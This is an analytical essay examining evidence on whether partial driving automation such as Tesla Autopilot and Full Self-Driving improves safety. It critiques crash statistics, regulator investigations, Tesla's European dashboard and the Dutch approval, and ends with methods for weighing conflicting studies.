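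HLDI (2019) saw early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. Its later analysis of the Nissan Rogue found 8 percent fewer property damage claims with emergency braking and forward collision warning, and no further reduction with partial automation. On BMWs, the same two features were associated with a 13 percent reduction, which rose to 25 percent with adaptive cruise control. The cars with adaptive cruise control also had a more capable emergency brake, which may explain the improvement. Adding lane centring, which completes partial automation, again brought no further reduction.

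Insurance claims include motorway pile-ups but also scrapes in car parks, where partial automation is irrelevant. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at crashes that partial automation might prevent, which on highways were rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures. She then repeated the analysis on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers seldom use it. If partial automation were preventing the crashes, the benefit should have largely disappeared on these slower roads.

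These are the crash rates of cars with partial automation divided by those of cars with only the relevant crash-avoidance features, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A figure below 1 favours partial automation:

| Cars and type of crash | Highways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
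| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The second column makes it hard to believe that ProPILOT Assist caused the one-quarter drop in crashes in the first, since the apparent benefit was at least as large where the system was mostly off. Careful drivers may have been more likely to buy the option. Better headlights may also have helped, since the lane-departure gap was widest in the dark.

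Cicchino rightly concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a safety benefit, but her study is also poor evidence that no benefit exists. She didn't know how many of each car's miles were on highways. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did more highway driving than other Rogue owners, her method would have hidden some real benefit on highways and made a false one appear on slow roads.

She also didn't know when drivers had the system on. If they use it for a share *u* of their highway miles, and it multiplies their crash rate by *R* while it is on, the comparison between cars will show a ratio of

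1 + *u*(*R* − 1)

Volvo drivers in an earlier trial used Pilot Assist for 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles, depending on the version. At 10 percent use, a system that halved the crash rate while it was on would produce a ratio of 0.95, and one that doubled it would produce 1.10. Both are well inside the BMW interval, which is based on 72 highway crashes in cars with partial automation. These data therefore can't show whether partial automation greatly reduces or greatly increases the risk of a crash while it is on.

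Even a very good system could prevent only a limited share of crashes, because in 2021 only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States were of the relevant types and on interstate highways.

### When the record has the wrong cause

Police reports are also a poor record of what drivers were doing. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) matched nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes with data from safe-driving apps on drivers' phones. The apps recorded phone use in the 30 seconds before 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes. Police noted phone use in less than 1 percent of either type.

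IIHS cautiously described this as an undercount by a factor of at least seven. In the two-vehicle crashes, the apps recorded phone use 1,230 times and the police 39 times, a ratio of about 32. Many of the 1,230 cases involved an unlocked screen that the driver may not have been looking at. If we count only drivers who tapped, swiped or handled the phone in the last ten seconds, the apps still recorded 17 times as many cases as the police. The drivers had volunteered for safe-driving programmes, so other drivers may use their phones more.

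Crash records probably miss phone use more often in manual driving than in partially automated driving, because a crash on Autopilot attracts more scrutiny than an ordinary one. An undercount that affected all crashes equally would hide the size of the problem but wouldn't distort comparisons. As an invented example, suppose phone use preceded 80 of 1,000 crashes in manual driving and 80 of 1,000 on Autopilot. The police might record about three of the manual cases, while investigators who examined the cars' logs might find 40 of the Autopilot cases. Phone use would then appear more than ten times as common in Autopilot crashes, although it was equally common in both.

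The app data don't show that phone use caused the crashes, either. To estimate its effect, researchers would also need to know how often the same drivers used their phones on trips that ended safely.

### What investigators can establish

Federal investigators examine far fewer crashes, but they find out much more about each. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and recommends changes. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida in 2016, the NTSB cited the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, and the lorry driver's failure to give way. In California in 2018, Autopilot steered a car towards a highway barrier and the driver did not react. The NTSB found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. In both cases it also criticised how the car monitored its driver.

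Investigators can also clear the automation of blame. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Early reports, including The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), said the car had reportedly been using driver assistance. A month later, Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, so a crash count based on the early reports would have misclassified this one.

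The Autopilot investigation by NHTSA, which can order recalls, covered 956 reported crashes up to August 2023, according to InsideEVs. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that 13 of the crashes were fatal. The agency concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a product that drivers could use so freely. It also noticed a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky*.

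These findings contradict any claim that Autopilot users always stay vigilant. They show that drivers sometimes fail to notice an obvious hazard, Autopilot sometimes fails to deal with it, and the car's reminders sometimes don't regain the driver's attention in time. The 2019 MIT team had no crashes in its data, so it could not have observed this sequence ending in one.

They don't establish how often it happens or how much inattention raises the risk. Investigators start from crashes, so they never see the trips on which an inattentive driver got home safely. Suppose the driver was inattentive in 80 percent of a set of Autopilot crashes. If drivers are inattentive for 30 percent of their time on Autopilot, inattention multiplies the crash rate by about nine:

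(0.8 / 0.3) / (0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 9.3

The crash files would be the same whether or not drivers using Autopilot were inattentive 80 percent of the time. People driving manually also hit plainly visible things, so investigators would need a comparison group before they could say that Autopilot had made such crashes more common.

### The recall, and NHTSA's open inquiries

In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall every car it had built with Autopilot. It sent out software meant to strengthen the controls against misuse. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

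NHTSA doubted early on that the update was enough and opened a query in April 2024. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes by then. Without knowing how many miles those cars had driven, we can't tell whether 20 was an improvement. The agency's own tests are more informative. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began. The query still seems to be open.

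Two other inquiries concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the driver must also supervise:

- NHTSA is examining whether the system notices when glare or fog has degraded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of cars at about 3.2 million and says this step typically precedes a recall. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information.
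- An investigation opened in October 2025 concerns cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes, among 2.88 million cars, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

The first is more directly relevant to supervision, because a driver who has learned to rely on warnings is in danger when none comes. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in federal filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*), but redactions limited what the public could learn about them.

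The outcome of any of these cases supports only limited conclusions. When NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, it said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

### Forty-three videos

In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked federal regulators what they would do about Tesla drivers who sleep with Full Self-Driving on. He was responding to NBC News, which had found 43 videos, 17 of them posted that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) says, despite its headline, that the drivers were asleep "or otherwise distracted", so fewer than 43 may have been sleeping. California had also issued 13 citations.

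The videos are good evidence that Tesla's monitoring can fail. Owners described getting round it with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. One told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and that the taboo against doing so had faded as the system improved. This is consistent with complacency, but it is only one man's account.

We can't get a rate from the videos, because nobody knows what share of such episodes people film and post. The 43 videos would represent 430 episodes if that share is one in ten, but 430,000 if it is one in 10,000. A rise in the number of videos from year to year could mean more sleeping drivers, more cars with the system, or more people looking for something to film.

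Comparing the videos with manual driving would also be misleading. People also doze off when driving manually, but they usually wake or leave the road within seconds, before anyone can film them. Automation lets the episode last long enough for someone to film it. That probably makes each episode less likely to end in a crash, but it may also make people more willing to risk falling asleep.

### From glances to crashes

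If crashes are too rare to count, researchers can try to estimate the risk from something more common, such as glances away from the road. According to IIHS, looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash.

Researchers estimate figures like this from naturalistic recordings. They check where the driver was looking just before each crash or near-crash, then do the same for randomly chosen ordinary moments, which supply the missing exposure data. Suppose a long glance preceded 40 of 200 crashes and near-crashes, giving odds of 40 to 160, or 1 to 4. If drivers were also taking a long glance in 200 of 1,800 ordinary moments, the odds there were 1 to 8. The odds of a long glance were therefore twice as high before a crash or near-crash. Because these events are rare, long glances roughly double the risk, provided that drivers don't tend to look away at more dangerous moments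 or in more dangerous places.

SHRP 2, the source of Goodall's road adjustment, kept recordings of both possible crashes and random samples. Its drivers took part before Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015. A relationship measured in manual driving may not hold under partial automation, for several reasons with opposing effects.

Partial automation keeps steering and monitoring the gap to the car ahead when the driver looks down, so each glance could be much safer than it is when driving by hand. Cicchino cites studies in which adaptive cruise control lengthened following distances, and one in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on. In a simple example where automation makes long glances five times as common, the car would have to handle 80 percent of the hazards that arise during them to keep the total risk from glances unchanged. If it handled 95 percent, the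 risk would fall to a quarter of the original, and if it handled half, the risk would rise to two and a half times the original.

Nobody has measured that percentage, and the calculation leaves out two things that would make automation look worse. First, the glances get longer, sometimes more than eight seconds in Volvo's test-track experiment, and we can't judge how dangerous that is from a figure for two-second glances. Second, drivers supervising automation may respond badly even after they look up, as other drivers in that experiment did when they waited for the car to brake. A manual driver who looks back at the road is usually back in charge, but a supervisor still has to realise that the car isn't going to act.

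## Manufacturers' data and how regulators have weighed them

Carmakers have data that could answer several questions crash records leave open. They know when the automation was on, how far each car drove with it and, increasingly, where the driver was looking. But they rarely share the data with outsiders, and they benefit if it makes their cars look safe.

### How a study can depend on a company

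A study is company-adjacent if its funding, data, staff, participants or access depend on a firm with a stake in the result. Much of the research on partial automation fits that description, so the label does little to separate good studies from bad ones. It helps more to look at each tie on its own:

| Tie | What it can distort | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Which questions researchers study | IIHS rates carmakers on attention reminders, and paid for the analysis of reminders in the Tesla Model 3 |
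| Who holds the data | What outsiders can check | Only Tesla knows how far its cars drive with the automation on |
| Who employs the researchers | How they read unclear results | The lead author of Volvo's test-track study worked for Volvo |
| Who takes part | Whether the results apply to ordinary drivers | The drivers in that study were Volvo employees too |
| Who may publish | Which results the public sees | Google waited years before showing reporters its videos of inattentive employees |

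Companies helped pay for the 2019 MIT study, but they didn't employ the researchers or approve the conclusions. When Tesla studies its own cars, it controls nearly everything in the table.

Insurers have a better incentive than carmakers to be accurate, since they pay for crashes and lose money if they misjudge the risk. But IIHS has told carmakers to monitor drivers more closely, so it also has a position to defend. Both of its overstatements about the Volvo drivers made partial automation look worse. However, its sister organisation HLDI did report early signs that Nissan's system prevented crashes.

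Suppliers can gain from different findings, depending on what they sell. A firm that sells steering and braking systems would benefit from evidence that partial automation is safe. Seeing Machines, which supplies the driver-monitoring technology in General Motors' Super Cruise, has more to gain from evidence that drivers stop watching the road.

Prominent critics have industry ties as well. Missy Cummings, who called the MIT study deeply flawed, sat on the board of Veoneer, a maker of sensors and driver-assistance equipment, before she joined NHTSA as an adviser in 2021. Dan O'Dowd, who has paid for television adverts against Tesla's Full Self-Driving, runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems to carmakers. These ties, like Tesla's, are good reasons to check what the critics say, but they don't make their objections wrong.

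### The 40 percent claim

In January 2017, NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, which had followed the fatal crash in Florida. NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer, from 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles to 0.8. It calculated both rates from data that Tesla supplied. Tesla repeated the figure in 2018, after the fatal crash in California, as a U.S. government finding.

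Quality Control Systems, a small statistics consultancy in Maryland, asked to see the mileage data. The government refused, so the consultancy sued and got the data in late 2018. Its report came out in February 2019, two years after NHTSA's.

For most of the 43,781 cars, Tesla had not supplied an exact odometer reading for when it installed Autosteer. It had only an earlier reading and a later one, so nobody could tell which miles in between came before the installation. NHTSA left those miles out, and most of them belonged to cars with little or no recorded driving before Autosteer.

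Suppose a group of cars drives 10 million miles before Autosteer and 10 million after, with ten crashes in each period. The true rate is 1 crash per million miles in both periods. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the data but all ten crashes are counted, the earlier rate appears to be 1.67, and the crash rate seems to fall by 40 percent.

Only 5,714 cars had exact mileage for both periods. Among those, airbag crashes rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59 percent. Tesla objected that the consultancy had discarded the data from all the other cars. That is a good reason not to believe the 59 percent figure, and the consultancy itself cautioned that the data might not be reliable. But the objection doesn't make the 40 percent figure more credible, because that figure depends on the cars with missing mileage.

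Even with perfect mileage data, NHTSA's comparison could not have shown that Autosteer prevented crashes, because it compared cars before and after they received the feature, regardless of whether anyone was using it. In 2018, after Tesla had been quoting the figure for more than a year, NHTSA said that it had made only a cursory comparison and had not assessed whether Autosteer worked.

### Seven times farther between crashes

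Tesla has more recently claimed that cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, a Tesla policy manager sent this figure to Swedish regulators in April 2026. His slides also included the claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, which assumes that a Tesla using FSD replaces every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles.

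Reuters found two mismatches in the comparison behind Tesla's sevenfold figure. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but the American average included much milder crashes. Tesla also compared its cars with a fleet that is much older and has fewer safety features. Landes reports in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* that Reuters estimated the first mismatch alone inflated the advantage about threefold. Correcting for it would reduce the advantage from sevenfold to a little over twofold.

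Tesla has published a fairer comparison in its *Article 39* dashboard, which it prepared for European regulators. The dashboard counts crashes the same way for cars on FSD and for Teslas that people drove by hand. In North America from January to October 2025, cars on FSD had 382 major collisions, meaning ones that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, in 1.91 billion miles, or one every 5 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one every 2 million miles.

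FSD did more of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarer. If the manually driven cars had crashed at their own rates on FSD's mix of roads, they would have had about 753 major collisions over the same distance:

| Comparison | Distance between crashes on FSD, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Tesla's claim, against the average American driver | 7 times |
| The same, with Reuters' correction for crash type | About 2.3 times |
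| Against manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.5 times |
| The same, on FSD's mix of roads | 2.0 times |

Car age matters too. Among Teslas driven by hand, older cars without active safety features had a major collision every 850,000 miles, more than twice as often as newer ones. Tesla uses the older cars as a second comparison group because they resemble the average car on the road. This comparison produces Tesla's largest reductions, of 71 to 90 percent, but much of that gap is not due to FSD.

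The last row of the table probably still overstates FSD's benefit. Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with its newest computer, Hardware 4, but doesn't describe a similar limit on the manual group in its collision study. Goodall's adjustment for road type cut Autopilot's apparent advantage from 43 to 10 percent, and Tesla's four road types can't account for everything that makes one drive easier than another. Tesla's data are compatible with FSD halving the crash rate, which would be a large benefit, but also with a much smaller benefit.

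### The Dutch approval

FSD doesn't meet the UN rules for driver assistance, so Tesla needed an exemption to sell it in the European Union. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology. In *ADAS L2 developments*, slides for European officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) of the Dutch vehicle authority quote the condition: the manufacturer must present test results proving "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirements it wants waived.

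The legal test is therefore whether FSD is as safe as a driver-assistance system that follows the rules. Tesla's dashboard mostly compares FSD with manual driving instead. Even if FSD drivers crash less than manual drivers, FSD would fail the legal test if they crash more than they would in a car that had to stop making its own lane changes whenever they looked away.

The Dutch authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after examining it for more than 18 months. RDW first said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. By June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* said only that it was "at least as safe". The weaker claim is closer to the legal standard, but RDW has not published evidence for either.

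RDW did its own testing and reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. That is enough to check whether the car stops at crossings or whether its warnings work, but much too little to measure a crash rate. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 3,000 hours is 90,000 miles. By Tesla's figures, European owners driving manually travel about nine times that distance between collisions, including minor ones.

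Test runs also can't show how an owner will supervise the car after six months. RDW needs evidence of this most, because its safety claim depends on the driver monitoring. It has at least asked Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

### What Tesla's dashboard contains

Tesla says that it sent the dashboard to regulators across the EU in April. It covers eight studies:

| Study | Subject | Main result |
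|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miles by type of road | 1.9 billion miles on FSD in North America, 63% of them on highways |
| 2 | Surrogate measures, such as hard braking | Fewer risky events on FSD on nearly every measure |
| 3 | Lane changes | 95–99% fewer minor collisions on FSD |
| 4 | Driver fatigue on highways | A third as many fatigue events per mile on FSD |
| 5 | Collisions in North America | 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than in manual driving with active safety features |
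| 6 | Test driving in Europe | No collisions in about 1 million miles on FSD |
| 7 | Six set routes in European cities | Over 99% of 233,000 tests passed |
| 8 | Driving above the speed limit | At or below the typical speed of nearby traffic in 98% of cases |

Tesla acknowledges that the first six studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Any of these could affect when people choose to use FSD, and Tesla accepts that its comparisons show associations, not cause and effect. The same document also calls FSD "demonstrably safer than manual driving". Tesla is right about the limits of its comparisons, and those limits mean the comparisons can't support that claim.

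Tesla also reports results that don't support its case. On European roads with the slowest local traffic, emergency braking was slightly more common on FSD than in manual driving. On highways, cars on FSD in North America had major collisions at the same rate as cars driven manually by ordinary European owners.

#### Trained staff against ordinary owners

European customers could not yet use FSD when Tesla gathered these data, so its European figures come from its own trained operators. Tesla compared them with figures for ordinary owners driving by hand. Any difference could therefore be due to the software or to the drivers.

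In Study 6, the operators drove about 994,000 miles on FSD without a collision. We would expect ordinary European Tesla owners to have about one collision, major or minor, over that distance on the same mix of roads. If collisions occur at random at that rate, there is a 35 percent chance of having none. The result is what we would expect from a safe system, but an average driver could easily have matched it.

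The operators also drove 1.95 million miles by hand to collect examples for training the software, and again had no collisions. Ordinary owners would have had about 2.3. This is the only comparison in which similar drivers used both methods, and since they had no collisions with either, we can't tell from it whether FSD helped.

#### Measures that stand in for crashes

Tesla had too few European miles to compare crashes, so it used surrogate measures. It counted emergency braking, harsh acceleration, hard cornering, and use of the horn and indicators.

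Emergency braking is the most relevant measure because it responds to an imminent collision. Tesla puts the European reduction at 77 to 97 percent outside local roads, though its regression table gives 70 percent for busy urban streets. The highway figure is based on four activations in about half a million miles. More importantly, the count omits hazards that neither FSD nor the emergency brake detects, and those are the hazards for which a driver matters most.

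Horn use is a worse measure because a driver who isn't watching the road will honk less. Tesla treats less honking as a sign of calmer driving, and notes that the driver has to press the horn. Gentle acceleration and regular signalling mostly reflect how Tesla built the software, and give little indication of whether the driver would notice when it made a mistake.

#### Evidence about attention

Three of Tesla's results concern the driver more directly. The first covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America. In 2.5 percent of them, the car had given the driver an attention reminder in the previous seven seconds. Tesla concludes that drivers were very attentive.

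An absence of reminders is not enough to support that conclusion. Mueller's Model 3 drivers apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before a reminder came, and a driver who has learned this will look attentive in Tesla's count. The figure is also not compared with manual driving. The 2.5 percent of lane changes that came soon after a reminder to pay attention or hold the wheel amount to 13 million in two months. One of the exemptions Tesla asked for would let FSD start a manoeuvre while such a reminder is showing.

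The second result comes from cameras that recorded where drivers of Tesla's European test cars looked during the five seconds before a lane change. Before moving left, 92.4 percent of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 90.7 percent of those driving manually. Before moving right, the figures were 91.8 and 81.4 percent. Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency.

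The people it recorded were trained test drivers at work, who knew the cars were filming them. Even if they were as careful as the figures suggest, that is little evidence of how commuters behave. Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results, but a short demonstration can't reveal habits that take months to form. A single glance was also enough to count, even if it was at the car's screen. Teslas can show blind-spot video there, so such a glance may be a proper check, but Morando's team treated the centre screen as one of the main places drivers looked when they weren't watching the road.

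In the third result, Tesla's monitoring system detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 highway miles on FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. That is evidence against the worry that supervising is tiring. However, Tesla says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If the system relies on signs such as drifting within the lane, it will detect fewer when the software is steering. Tesla would need to show that the detector works equally well in both modes.

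#### A pass rate and a takeover rate

Study 7 is the closest thing in the dashboard to a controlled test. Safety drivers made 611 drives with FSD on six difficult urban routes. Tesla divided each drive into hundreds of small tests, such as a crossing or a traffic light, and counted a test as failed if the safety driver had to step in. FSD passed 99 percent of the tests, and there were no safety-critical events.

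The same data look different when measured per mile, with 2,267 failures in about 14,200 miles, or one every six miles. Takeovers may have been somewhat rarer, because one takeover at a junction with traffic lights may count as two failures. Tesla also deliberately chose hard routes, and some takeovers only prevented a minor offence such as driving in a bus lane.

Still, the software and a trained person who stepped in about three times an hour together avoided safety-critical events. That is encouraging about supervision by professionals, but it doesn't show what would have happened with an ordinary owner in the seat. The 233,000 tests are also heavily clustered, since they are repeated passes over the same six routes.

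### What the researchers concluded, and the replies

Reuters twice asked researchers to review Tesla's evidence. The first time, eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the headline American figures. DutchNews' *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* reports that ten of them called the figures misleading marketing and not a serious safety study.

The seven members of the second group looked at the European studies for Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. They said Tesla had driven too few miles on FSD in Europe to compare crash rates, and that honking and indicator use are poor guides to danger. They accepted hard braking as a better measure, though its link to crashes is not well established. They also objected to the use of professional drivers. All seven said the research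 gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

Reuters chose these researchers, and a news agency has reasons to prefer a striking story, so "ten out of eleven" shouldn't count as a poll of the field. But most of their objections are easy to check against Tesla's dashboard, and those objections are sound. If anything, the seven could have emphasized the operators' zero collisions in manual driving more.

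RDW responded to the first review by saying it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and performs its own tests. In *No, Reuters, Tesla FSD Supervised's safety is not "misleading"*, an article on a trade site for electric-car enthusiasts, Alvarez (2026) bases a defence on this response, arguing that the disputed figures came from the United States and described a different version of the software, and that RDW had not based its decision on them.

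That is a good defence of RDW against the first review. There is no evidence that the sevenfold claim persuaded the Dutch, and RDW itself warns that the American and European versions are not comparable. But the defence doesn't extend to the dashboard, where Tesla's only large comparison of crash rates uses American data. If the two versions aren't comparable, those data are weak support for a European approval. The defence also doesn't cover Greece, where a regulator justified plans to approve FSD by citing a fall in accidents in data from "the other side of the Atlantic". By contrast, a Norwegian official told Tesla owners that he found it hard to relate the company's "self-produced" figures to official accident statistics.

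RDW has also described its use of Tesla's data in two ways. Sterling reports in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* that RDW said it had not relied on data Tesla submitted. In its own explanation, RDW says it did use Tesla's data, after checking how the company had collected them and having its experts review the statistics. RDW compared FSD test cars with recent Teslas without FSD, all driven in Europe. The second account is more detailed and more believable, and there is nothing wrong with using a company's data after an audit. But RDW doesn't say who was driving the cars. If Tesla's operators drove the test cars and its customers drove the others, the comparison would be unfair even if an audit confirmed that the numbers were accurate.

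#### Pressure and secrecy

Reuters obtained emails showing that Tesla repeatedly asked RDW to scale back its examination and had some success in setting the terms of the tests. Tesla also balked at a bill of €365,000, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Five experts on regulation told Reuters that the friendly tone of RDW's replies made them doubt its impartiality.

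RDW answered that contact with a manufacturer is routine and doesn't compromise its independence. In its own slides on these approvals, RDW calls for close collaboration with the manufacturer from an early stage, so polite emails are weak evidence of favouritism. Concessions on test methods would be much stronger evidence, but to judge them, outsiders would need to see what RDW conceded and what it did instead.

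Independent researchers mostly cannot examine the manufacturers' data. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, report that the regulators have withheld the safety data, and RDW cites commercial sensitivity. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning group that had already opposed hands-off systems of this kind, complains in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a safety benefit. The Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval. He told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that his ministry had RDW's assessment but that he had not gone through the billions of data points himself. No minister could review that much data, so it matters whether independent researchers are allowed to.

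#### The first months on Dutch roads

Ordinary Dutch owners have been using the system since April. Their driving should eventually produce better evidence than anything in the dashboard. In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres on FSD without any "relevant incidents". Alvarez reports that Tesla counted three collisions in 23 million kilometres, all in towns.

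At the rates of European owners driving by hand, we would expect about four major collisions over that distance, or about 17 collisions if minor ones count too. Tesla's three collisions would therefore be impressive if it counted minor ones, but would mean almost nothing if it counted only major ones. Alvarez also reports no highway collisions, and says highway crashes were about 3.5 times rarer than for human drivers. A count of zero can't produce that ratio, so Tesla must have calculated it in some other way.

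### The European vote

The EU's member states will decide next, in a technical committee where approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the Dutch approval and those of nearly a dozen other countries. Approval would have effects beyond Tesla. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that it would oblige the European Commission to seek matching changes to the UN rules.

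As of 4 December 2026, the vote was due on 15 December. France, which had been among the strongest critics, said it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Two days earlier, Jakobi had reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission still required safety changes before it could grant approval.

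Tesla had already made concessions. It tightened driver monitoring, cut the maximum speed drivers can set from 50 percent above the limit to 10 percent, and renamed the system from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. In April, the Swedish Transport Administration had urged the committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed.

These changes suggest that regulators gave more weight to specific, visible risks than to the dispute over crash rates. That seems sensible, given how little the crash data can show. But the countries will vote on a system that monitors drivers differently from the version Tesla tested in 2025. Stricter monitoring will probably help, though nobody has yet published evidence of how ordinary owners respond to it.

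### When a company's evidence goes against it

Google once had a supervised system of its own. In 2012, it lent test cars to employees from outside the project for their motorway commutes. They promised to watch the road throughout and knew cameras in the car were filming them. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Other videos showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping.

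Google gave up on partially autonomous systems and set out to build cars that need no driver. John Krafcik, who ran the project after it became Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the company's findings were "pretty scary". He said drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

Google's account is stronger evidence than a similar one from a rival would have been. Google had a system that worked well enough to lend out, and after seeing the videos it dropped a product it could have sold years before a driverless one. The drivers also had good reason to behave, because their employer was watching. Volvo's test-track study, in which more than a quarter of the Volvo employees who took part hit an obstacle, deserves some extra weight for the same reasons.

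But Google's interests had changed by the time its staff described the trial in public, in 2014 and 2015. The company had committed to driverless cars, and the story had become an argument for that approach and against supervised systems like Tesla's. Google has never published how many employees took part, how many hours they drove or how often they were inattentive. We can be fairly confident that the lapses happened and alarmed the company, but we can't estimate a rate from them, just as we can't from the 43 videos of Tesla drivers.

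### What makes company data credible

Whether outsiders can test a study's claims matters more than who paid for it. NHTSA's 40 percent figure stood for two years because no outsider could see the mileage behind it. Tesla has an even more direct interest in the results on its dashboard, but the dashboard deserves more credit in one respect. Tesla published enough counts and mileages for readers to find that the European comparison was zero against zero, and to recalculate the claimed ratio of seven as two.

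A regulator's audit also makes a company's data more credible, but only in some respects. RDW's experts could have caught the missing odometer readings of 2017, but they can't make trained operators' results representative of customers' or recover the weather and traffic data that Tesla didn't record. When a regulator says it has validated a company's data, we still need to know what comparison it used the data to make.

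A company's result is more believable if it went against the company's interests at the time. Google's decision to drop its product meets that standard better than its later decision to discuss it. Small admissions also add credibility. Tesla's list of missing controls makes the rest of the dashboard somewhat easier to trust, although it also shows that Tesla knew its stronger claims went too far.

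The biggest gap in Tesla's evidence on supervision is that its published data on where drivers look come from trained operators in its own test cars, not from customers. Tesla has cameras in its customers' cars, and tens of thousands of European owners now use the system. A spokesman for the European Transport Safety Council suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify. Tesla has little to lose by agreeing if customers supervise as well as the trained operators do.

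## How to weigh studies that disagree

Counting the studies on each side would not settle the question, because several used the same programme's recordings and share its weaknesses. Trusting the largest dataset would be worse, since a carmaker will nearly always have it. Medical researchers have faced both problems for decades, and their methods carry over to driving fairly well. The procedure has five steps:

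1. State exactly what each study estimates, which is its target quantity.
2. Decide whether the studies conflict or answer different questions.
3. List each study's likely biases, with their direction and rough size.
4. Combine the results, allowing for those biases.
5. Change the judgements and see how far the answer moves.

A bias here is an error that more data of the same kind would not remove.

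### Whether there is a conflict at all

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, ask reviewers to begin by writing down the question they want answered, including who is studied, what they do, what that is compared with, and which outcome is measured. For driving, the question might be how much more often the same ordinary owners are distracted on the same motorways when partial automation is on than when it is off.

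Studies in this debate often estimate different things. The 2019 MIT team estimated the share of takeovers in tricky situations that were late, with no comparison group. Victor's team estimated the share of Volvo employees who hit an obstacle on a test track. A useful test is whether two results could both be true of the same drivers on the same day. The MIT team's count of zero late responses and Morando's finding that drivers took long glances at the centre screen pass this test, so a reader can accept both.

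Differences in length of exposure can explain why studies disagree, but they are easy to overlook. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) re-examined three kinds of evidence on blood pressure and heart disease: drug trials, studies that followed people for years, and studies of people born with genes that lower blood pressure. All three linked lower pressure to less heart disease, but the effect was smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic studies. The known biases would have produced the opposite order. The results made sense given how long people had had lower blood pressure, which was about 5 years in the trials, 13 in the follow-up studies and 55 in the genetic ones.

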